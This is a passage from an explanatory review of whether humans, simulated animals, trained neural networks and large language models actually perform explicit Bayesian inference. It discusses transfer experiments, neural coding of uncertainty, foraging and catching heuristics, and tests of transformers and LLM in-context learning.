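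People gave the new, widely scattered dots slightly less weight than the dots with medium scatter, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.103). They trusted the dots far more than they should have in both conditions. As Kiryakova and colleagues point out, this shrinks the expected difference, so the experiment may have been too small to detect it. The results also didn't support a lookup table, because the weight on the new dots didn't fall with further practice, even though feedback could have corrected it.

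In another version, 12 people received the same training and a hint that one octopus tended to stay in a particular area while the other moved quite a bit. They did give the widely scattered dots less weight than the moderately scattered ones (p = 0.034), and a direct comparison of the two versions also showed that the hint made a difference. The hint concerned only the prior, but it changed how people used a new kind of evidence, which is hard to explain if each response came from its own entry in a table. Even so, their weights were far from the Bayesian ones.

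Twelve further people saw all three levels of scatter from the beginning, so they had nothing to transfer, but they also relied too heavily on the dots. The large errors in the first two experiments therefore don't by themselves show that people failed to recombine what they had learned. The best of Kiryakova and colleagues' three models assumed that people allowed for their own imprecision in finding the centre of the dots, but ignored that this centre was itself an unreliable guide. A person who made this mistake could still apply Bayes' rule, but with the wrong noise variance.

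Lin, Do and colleagues (2024) devised a transfer score in *Are we really Bayesian?* to separate such misjudgements from a failure to transfer. They used each person's earlier responses to estimate how wide that person seemed to think the prior was, and how noisy they seemed to think the cues were. The score is the actual change in the person's weight divided by the change these estimates predict for the new combination. A score of 1 means full transfer and 0 means none. In the example above, someone whose weight should rise from 0.5 to 0.8 but reaches only 0.65 scores 0.5.

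Their participants used five splashes to guess where a coin was in a pond. In the first experiment, they practised with two of the four combinations of prior and noise and then met a new one, much as in the example. Among 96 people, the average score was 0.59 for those who had learned the two priors one after the other and 0.46 for those who had learned them together, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the experiment was repeated with 159 people, the median scores were 0.52 and 0.50. People therefore made about half of the adjustment that their own earlier behaviour implied. During the test they saw only a running score, not the coin's positions, and they did no better on the last ten trials with the new combination than on the first ten, so they hadn't gradually learned the new response.

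The second experiment used one prior and varied the noise. Some participants practised with low and high noise and were then tested on medium noise, while others practised with low and medium noise and were then tested on high noise. The median transfer score was 0.85 when the new noise level was inside the practised range and 0.35 when it was outside. A larger replication found scores of 0.84 and 0.40. Someone who had learned how the task worked and applied Bayes' rule should have scored equally well in both cases, while a lookup table that could not generalise to new noise levels would have scored zero in both.

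The Bayesian model still fitted best of the four that Lin and colleagues compared. The others were a straight-line mapping from scatter to weight, a rule that ignored the prior, and a model that stored remembered examples. They suggest that people may instead learn to recognise which response suits each kind of cue. Responses learned this way would approximate the posterior where people have had practice and be unreliable elsewhere. Such learning would explain the difference between 0.85 and 0.35, but it wasn't among the models they fitted.

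The scores in the second experiment are also sensitive to small errors in the measured weight, because people often gave the cue nearly all the weight. A weight of 0.98 implies that the prior's variance is 49 times that of the noise, and a weight of 0.99 implies 99 times. A change of 0.01 therefore roughly doubles the estimated variance on which the prediction depends. Lin and colleagues excluded participants with extreme scores for this reason, and they acknowledge the loss of data as a weakness.

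Other evidence suggests that people don't always store the information they would need for transfer. In *Previous Motor Actions Outweigh Sensory Information in Sensorimotor Statistical Learning* (2021), people had to combine visual information from several trials to find a hidden target. The model that best described their behaviour stored their previous decisions rather than the visual cues. People didn't transfer what they had learned in one context to another, although the priors in the two contexts were almost the same.

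Lin and colleagues note that people adjust much better when the noise is familiar, such as poor visual contrast, or when the experimenter shows the prior on the screen. Good performance with familiar noise may show that people can use Bayes' rule when the task suits them. But it's weaker evidence for explicit inference, because people have had a lifetime of seeing things in poor light in which to learn a very large lookup table.

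They also describe the reverse test, which changes the prior and the noise but keeps the correct response the same. In the example above, the correct weight on the cues is 0.5 both for the narrow prior with low noise and for the wide prior with high noise. Someone who has learned only the response will still be correct after moving from the first condition to the second. An explicit Bayesian can see at once that the cues are more scattered, but needs time to discover that the prior has widened. Until then, they will give the cues a weight of 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 and do worse than someone who learned only the response.

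### The explicit-Bayes hypothesis

In *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition* (2026), Xue and Rahnev argue that the debate has stalled because researchers don't say which level of analysis their claims concern. When a Bayesian model fits behaviour well, researchers are tempted to conclude that people use Bayes' rule, even if the model was only meant to describe the problem that people solve. Xue and Rahnev propose separately testing the narrower claim that the mind's algorithms explicitly apply Bayes' rule.

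Under Xue and Rahnev's definition, a model that applies Bayes' rule is an explicit-Bayes model even if it has a false prior, the wrong rewards or a poor estimate of the noise. The operator who wrongly believes that the gauge's noise variance is 20 would qualify, but the plain integral controller would not, even though it performs better. Some models that rely on random sampling or on responses learned in advance also don't qualify, although their designers intended them to approximate Bayesian inference. Xue and Rahnev don't consider this a criticism of such models, which can still be Bayesian at the computational level.

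To test whether people explicitly use Bayes' rule in a particular task, researchers fit several models to the data and see whether the best-fitting one applies the rule. For example, somebody judging whether a briefly flashed image belongs to category A or category B might use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each category, or might compare the strength of their internal evidence with a threshold. If the threshold model fits better, that is evidence against explicit use of Bayes' rule in that task. If the two models predict the same responses, the result isn't evidence either way, and researchers need data that can distinguish them.

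Xue and Rahnev recommend simple tasks with many conditions. In their example, people judge whether a striped patch tilts left or right, under four priors, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast. This makes 64 conditions, enough to distinguish models that would look alike in any single condition. The result still depends on which models the researchers compare, since they may have left out a better one. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, for example, a Bayesian model came out best in the comparison, but the pattern of transfer suggested a different explanation.

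Xue and Rahnev consider confidence the most promising area, because people who rate their confidence are often being asked, in effect, for a probability. The main rival to the Bayesian account is that people report how strong the evidence feels. Suppose the internal evidence averages +1 for category A and −1 for category B, and the two categories are equally likely. The log odds on A are then twice the evidence divided by the noise variance. If the evidence is 1 and the noise variance is also 1, the probability of A is 88 per cent. With the same evidence and a noise variance of 4, it is 62 per cent. Someone who went by strength alone would be equally confident in both cases.

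At a single noise level, the two accounts are almost impossible to tell apart, because stronger evidence always means a higher probability. Xue and Rahnev cite three studies that compared models of both kinds and favoured the non-Bayesian ones. Two of these, including a 2025 preprint on choices among several alternatives, are their own work with Medha Shekhar. They call the findings preliminary, and all three studies concern only confidence in perceptual decisions. A person could use noise correctly when estimating a position and still ignore it when reporting how sure they feel.

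### Uncertainty in the activity of neurons

If the brain performs explicit inference, recordings of its activity should show some signal of how reliable the senses are, apart from its best estimate of what is there. According to one influential theory, a single group of neurons can carry both. Each neuron in the group fires most for its own preferred orientation of a line, so a plot of activity against preferred orientation forms a hill. The position of the hill gives the estimate, and the total firing gives the reliability.

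The theory is exact in an idealised case. Suppose many neurons with evenly spaced preferences fire at random and independently, and each neuron's average response follows a Gaussian curve centred on its preferred orientation, with a variance of 100. Starting from a flat prior, the posterior variance is then 100 divided by the total number of spikes. A clear image that produces 25 spikes gives a variance of 4, or a standard deviation of 2 degrees, while a faint one that produces 4 spikes gives a standard deviation of 5 degrees. If two such groups receive independent evidence about the same line, adding their spikes combines the evidence correctly, because the reciprocals of the variances also add.

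Some experimental results fit this picture. Edgar Walker and colleagues recorded activity in the visual cortex of monkeys that were sorting lines into categories by orientation, in a task where the correct choice depended on how uncertain the orientation was. The researchers decoded a likelihood for every possible orientation from the activity on each trial. These likelihoods predicted the monkeys' choices better than a single best estimate did, even among trials with the same true orientation. Iris Vilares and colleagues scanned people who were combining a learned prior with noisy visual cues. Uncertainty in the cues correlated with activity in early visual areas, while uncertainty in the prior correlated with activity elsewhere, including the putamen and the orbitofrontal cortex.

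Separate locations for the two kinds of uncertainty would fit with explicit inference in the brain. But a brain scan shows which areas become more active when a prior is wide, and that activity could also come from people paying more attention or being surprised more often. Walker's result is stronger because the decoded uncertainty helped predict the animals' behaviour, but it does not show how the animals used that uncertainty. A network could learn through feedback to respond differently when firing is weak, without using Bayes' rule to combine that signal with a prior.

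Researchers also disagree about where the brain gets its estimate of sensory noise. In the theory above, it comes from current neural activity. On another account, the brain combines current input with its recent estimates of the noise, because conditions such as fog usually change slowly. If so, someone who steps out of fog into clear air should briefly continue to distrust their eyes, even though their visual neurons are already firing more.

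A more direct test would be to change the neural signal itself, by making the whole group of visual neurons fire more without moving the hill. The theory predicts that the animal would then rely more on its eyes and less on its prior. For instance, with a prior variance of 4, raising the count from 25 spikes to 100 should increase the weight on the visual evidence from 0.5 to 0.8.

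## Rules of thumb and trained networks that come close to Bayesian performance

Researchers know the rule that a simulated animal or a trained network follows, or can at least inspect it, which they can't do with a person. They can therefore measure how close the system comes to Bayesian performance and then check how it achieves that performance.

### Foraging by energy reserves

Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues (2018), in *Trust your gut*, simulated a small animal that has to survive the winter. Conditions are either good or bad and switch with probability 0.01 in each time step of about an hour, so each spell lasts about 100 hours on average. The animal chooses how intensively to forage, on a scale from 0 to 1. At full intensity, it finds food with probability 0.7 per step in good conditions and 0.3 in bad ones. Each find provides 5 or 6 units of energy, and staying alive uses 1 unit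 per step. The animal can store up to 100 units and starves at zero. Foraging exposes it to predators, and large reserves increase the danger by making it less agile.

One version of the animal is a Bayesian learner that keeps a running probability that conditions are good. At full intensity, finding food multiplies the odds on good conditions by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and finding nothing divides them by the same number. At half intensity, a find still multiplies the odds by 2.3, but a failure only multiplies them by 0.65/0.85, or about 0.76, because an animal that puts less effort into searching will often find nothing even when food is plentiful. The learner also allows for the chance that conditions have just switched.

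Another version keeps no record of its finds, and its foraging intensity depends only on its current reserves. Higginson and colleagues calculated the best rule they could find for each version and compared the animals' chances of surviving 2,000 steps, or roughly 100 days. With the baseline settings, the difference was 0.04 per cent, or about four animals in 10,000. (The paper gives the baseline chances of finding food as 0.7 and 0.3 in one place and 0.75 and 0.25 in another.) The difference was below 1 per cent for most other settings they tried. They couldn't prove they had found the best possible reserve rule, but a better one would only narrow the gap.

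The rule works because reserves rise when food is plentiful and fall when it is scarce, so they summarise many past events in one number, like the running sum in an integral controller. But the summary isn't exact. Ten failures in a row at half intensity should take a Bayesian from even odds to about 1 to 15, ignoring the chance of a switch, while the reserves fall by only 10 units out of 100. An animal whose reserves have just dropped to 50 also behaves exactly like one whose reserves have just climbed to 50, although their recent experiences point to different conditions.

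The loss is small partly because knowing the conditions helps little in this model. Even an animal that always knew the current conditions usually did much less than 5 per cent better than the other two. With reserves below 30, the informed animal forages harder in bad conditions because it is close to starving. Above 30, it forages less in bad conditions because it has enough reserves to wait. Near 30, the best intensity is about the same in good and bad conditions, so knowing which it faces makes almost no difference. The result therefore concerns survival and doesn't show that the two animals would agree about the conditions. When good and bad spells were long and roughly equal, the reserve rule still did much better than a rule based on one fixed estimate of the conditions.

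The reserve rule fails when spells last only about 20 steps and the food supply differs greatly between them. The reserves then respond too slowly when conditions turn bad, so the animal is more likely to die. Higginson and colleagues put animals in environments that changed faster or slower than the ones their rules suited. When the mismatch was large, the Bayesian learner did better than the reserve rule if spells were actually short, but worse if they were long. A Bayesian with false assumptions, like the operator of the rod machine who overestimated the gauge's noise, can therefore do worse than an animal that stores no probabilities.

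The paper doesn't show that real animals use such a rule. Higginson and colleagues suggest testing this by manipulating hormones that help to regulate feeding, such as ghrelin and leptin, so that an animal's apparent reserves no longer match its experience of finding food. The animal's behaviour would then show whether it relies on its reserves or learns from experience.

### Catching a ball

Kennaway pointed out that a fielder can use rules to catch a ball without predicting where it will land. One rule is to run so that the ball's compass direction from the fielder stays constant. If that direction stays constant while the distance shrinks, the fielder and the ball are on course to meet. Sailors use the same fact to recognise a collision course.

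Under another rule, the fielder runs so that the tangent of the ball's angle above the horizon rises at a constant rate. This tangent is the ball's height above the fielder's eyes divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. The height reaches zero when the ball comes down to eye level, so the tangent can still be rising steadily only if the distance reaches zero too, which means the fielder is in the right place. This is true whatever wind and spin do to the ball, provided the fielder can run fast enough to keep to the rule.

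Suppose a ball travels 15 metres in 3 seconds without air resistance, straight towards a fielder standing 6 metres beyond the landing point. After t seconds its height is about 4.9 × t × (3 − t) metres. If the fielder runs forward at a steady 2 metres per second, the horizontal gap between fielder and ball closes at 7 metres per second and equals 7 × (3 − t) metres. The tangent of the ball's angle of elevation, as seen by the fielder, is therefore 0.7 × t, which rises at a constant rate. A fielder who ran too slowly would see the rise slow down and could correct this by speeding up. The fielder then acts as a feedback controller and doesn't need to estimate the landing point.

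Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, simulated a catcher that performs explicit inference. It has a Gaussian belief about the positions and speeds of the ball and itself, updates this belief with a version of the Kalman filter, and repeatedly plans the movements with the lowest expected penalty. The penalty includes terms for missing the ball, being uncertain and using energy. Like people, the simulated catcher sees most clearly where it is looking and runs more slowly backwards than forwards.

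When the catcher could keep the ball in view all the way, its path fitted both rules. The tangent rose in a nearly straight line and the bearing stayed within about 5 degrees, roughly as it had in earlier experiments with people. The path also fitted two other catching rules from the literature. This remained true when Belousov and colleagues doubled all the distances.

The rules failed when the ball flew over the catcher's head and running backwards was too slow. The best plan then was to turn away, sprint towards the expected landing area and look back later. Belousov and colleagues also varied the reaction delay and how reliable the catcher's predictions were. With a long delay and reliable predictions, the catcher ran straight to the predicted spot. It kept turning back to look when its predictions were less reliable, and it missed the ball when the delay was long and the predictions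 were poor.

In some situations, the simulated optimal catcher's path looks as if the catcher were following the simple rules, so a fielder's path during an easy catch isn't enough to tell whether the fielder is using a rule or making predictions. Despite the paper's title, the simulations don't measure how well the rules perform, because Belousov and colleagues didn't simulate a catcher that followed only the rules and count its misses. Their planner was also only approximately optimal, because it assumed that future observations would match its expectations.

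Belousov and colleagues argue that only an internal model can explain catches in which the fielder turns away from the ball. The fielder certainly has to remember something about the ball while it is out of sight, which the simple rules don't provide for. But a practised fielder might instead have learned how far to run after each kind of hit, which would be much like looking up the distance in a printed table.

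The best path also depends on the fielder's goal. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) derives the best way to pursue a target that moves at a constant velocity. If only the final interception counts, the best path leads straight to the predicted meeting point. If distance from the target is penalised throughout the chase, the best path bends towards the target's current position. So a pursuer whose path bends this way may still be able to predict where the target will go.

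### Why training favours the Bayesian answer

An engineer can train an artificial neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, to improve its performance. The network may end up giving Bayesian answers even if the engineer never mentions Bayes' rule.

Suppose a network is trained on sequences of coin tosses. Half of the sequences come from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.75, and half from one that does so with probability 0.25. The network gives a probability for each toss, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome. Of the sequences that begin with a head, 62.5 per cent continue with another head. Predicting 0.625 therefore gives the lowest average penalty, about 0.954 bits, compared with 1.009 bits for predicting 0.75. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. After one head, the probability that the sequence comes from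 the 0.75 coin is 0.75, so the probability of another head is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, prove in general that when tasks come from some distribution, the predictions with the lowest average penalty are those of a Bayesian who uses that distribution as the prior. The strategy with the highest average reward over the distribution of tasks is also the Bayesian one. But the proof doesn't guarantee that a particular network can represent the best predictions or that training will find them. It also doesn't constrain the network's predictions on inputs that never occur in training.

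### Comparing a network's states with a Bayesian's

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether networks reach the Bayesian solution on 14 small tasks where that solution is known. In ten tasks, the network predicted the next observation, such as a coin toss. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. The networks were recurrent, meaning that they carry an internal state from one step to the next. After training, their behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian solution.

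They then compared internal states by looking for a function that maps each state of the network to a state of the Bayesian solution, so that both systems go through matching states and give matching outputs. Such a function resembles an interpretation map, but it maps to the states of another machine instead of directly to beliefs. They found good matches from the network to the Bayesian solution, but not always in the reverse direction.

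They suggest that the networks store unnecessary details. A Bayesian reaches the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, since only the numbers of heads and tails matter. A network may end up in a different state after each sequence. A function can then map both network states to the single Bayesian state, but no function can map that state back to both.

Matching states are weak evidence on their own. In the slot-machine tasks, even untrained networks had states that matched the Bayesian ones fairly well, probably because a large random network preserves nearly everything it receives. A function fitted afterwards can extract the counts even though the network doesn't use them, so comparing the outputs matters too. A good match on both states and outputs still doesn't establish explicit inference, because the Bayesian states in these tasks can be simple tallies, and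 the comparison didn't require finding a separate quantity for the prior.

### Small transformers and exact posteriors

Most recent work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models, which can use any earlier part of their input when making a prediction. Agarwal and colleagues trained small ones, with about 2.7 million weights, on tasks for which they could calculate the exact posterior. In one task, each sequence used a new random code that paired 20 symbols with 20 others. After seeing five pairs, a Bayesian gives each of the 15 unused symbols a probability of 1/15. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible codes and the network trained on only 100,000, so it couldn't have memorised them all.

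For new symbols, the network came very close to the Bayesian answer. On average over 2,000 new sequences, the probabilities that the network and a Bayesian gave to any set of answers differed by at most 0.027. But the simple rule of spreading the probability evenly over the unused symbols gives the exact Bayesian answer here.

Another task is more informative because the network had to combine new probabilities with new evidence in every sequence, as people did in the transfer tests. The network had to track a hidden state that changed at random, and each sequence began with new probabilities for those changes and for the symbols that each state produced. The corresponding gap was 0.018. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), a companion paper, reports that the match also held for sequences longer than those in training.

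Performance depended on the type of network. In a simpler memory test, the network had to recall which of 16 items went with a given cue. A transformer was right every time. An LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that Mikulik and colleagues had used, did no better than chance, even though its objective also favoured the correct answer.

Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, trained a network to judge whether a code for 16 symbols was a rotation, which moves every symbol the same number of places around a circle, or an arbitrary code. If both are equally likely beforehand, two pairs of a symbol and its encoded form that fit the same rotation raise the probability of a rotation to 0.94, and a third raises it to 0.995. When the symbols were ordinary numbers, the network learned to come fairly close to these values. When the symbols' meanings changed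 with every sequence and a key at the start gave them, it failed completely, and a network with 112 times as many weights also failed.

A Bayesian who could read the key would find both versions equally easy. The network also handled arbitrary symbols when their meanings stayed fixed, so the difficulty was in applying a new key while doing the arithmetic. These careful tests show that small transformers can learn some Bayesian calculations almost exactly, but the papers are preprints and share two authors, so other groups still need to replicate the results.

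### When the prior changes

A network can be Bayesian and still do badly on new tasks, because its training tasks determine its prior. Suppose engineers train a network on only three coins, which land heads with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and then test it on a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, a Bayesian who believes that only those three coins exist is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the coin is fair, and predicts heads with probability 0.5. A Bayesian who initially considered all probabilities of heads equally likely predicts heads with probability 0.696.

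According to *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), trained networks move between acting as if only their training tasks existed and acting as if a task could come from the whole distribution those tasks came from. Which behaviour they show depends on how varied the training tasks are and how long the networks train. Predicting a network's behaviour on a new task therefore requires knowing which prior it has learned, as well as whether it is approximately Bayesian.

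Results outside the training distribution are mixed. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on real data, its transformers produced posterior samples similar in quality to those from standard statistical methods. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) summarises this work and adds that the transformers often stayed close to the Bayesian answer when the test data differed from the training data. But *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) says that existing networks of this kind depend heavily on their training prior and have no explicit way to adopt a new one.

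Zhu and colleagues instead give the network several example datasets from related tasks before the dataset of interest, so that it can infer a suitable prior. They report that it matched Bayesian predictors that were given the correct prior, even for some kinds of prior that hadn't appeared in training. Transfer tests are meant to measure this flexibility. However, the information about the prior is separate only in the input, and the result doesn't show whether the network also stores the prior separately.

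### Tests of language models

Large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, can adapt to examples in their input without any change to their weights. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether this adaptation is Bayesian by checking for the martingale property, which every Bayesian predictor has when the order of the data doesn't matter. If a predictor has this property, its probability for a later observation, averaged over its own predictions for the observations in between, equals its probability for the next one.

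A Bayesian who starts with all biases equally likely and sees three heads and one tail assigns a probability of 2/3 to heads on the next toss. If that toss is a head, the probability of heads on the following toss becomes 5/7, and if it is a tail, 4/7. The weighted average, 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7, is again 2/3. When a model generates further tosses, its predictions should therefore not drift towards heads or tails on average. Researchers can run this test without knowing the model's prior, but passing it proves little, since a model that always answered 0.5 would pass.

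Falck and colleagues tested whether models from Llama 2 and Mistral to GPT-4 learn from examples in a Bayesian way. After 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 often didn't. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 more. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed with numbers from a Gaussian distribution, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the Bayesian predictions in other checks. Falck and colleagues concluded that the models' learning from examples isn't Bayesian.

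The tests are good evidence against exact Bayesian prediction in these older models, but weaker evidence against approximate Bayesian prediction. Small errors accumulate when a model continues from its own output. If each generated toss had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, about 22 per cent of runs of 25 would contain at least one error, compared with 63 per cent of runs of 100. Training on text also rewards predicting text well, and a list of tosses somebody made up may not behave like real tosses. Later training to follow instructions has a different goal, and Falck and colleagues suggest that this training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin tosses than the largest version of GPT-3.

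Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that language models often began with biased expectations about coins but then updated them broadly as Bayes' rule requires. They attribute most of the errors to these initial biases. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 tosses one at a time and found that their predictions usually moved in the right direction. But smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

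The overconfidence in *BayesBench* may come partly from the question. *BayesBench* asked the model to predict the next toss and treated the probability it gave to "heads" as its estimate of the coin's bias. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, the Bayesian estimate is about 0.75, but somebody who has to name one outcome should say "heads" every time. A model that treated the question as a request to name one outcome would look overconfident even if it had estimated the bias correctly.

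Performance can also decline during a long task. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared models' belief updates during games with the updates Bayes' rule required. The two were correlated at first, but as the games went on, the correlation weakened and the models' updates became smaller. Correlation alone would be a poor test, because a model whose updates were all half the correct size would still correlate perfectly.

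Dalal and colleagues also tried their code task on leading language models. The models favoured rotations when the evidence supported them, but their probabilities were about 55 times less accurate than those of the small network trained for the task. Dalal and colleagues treat this figure as rough because they could see only the language models' five most probable answers or a few samples, but had the small network's full set of probabilities.
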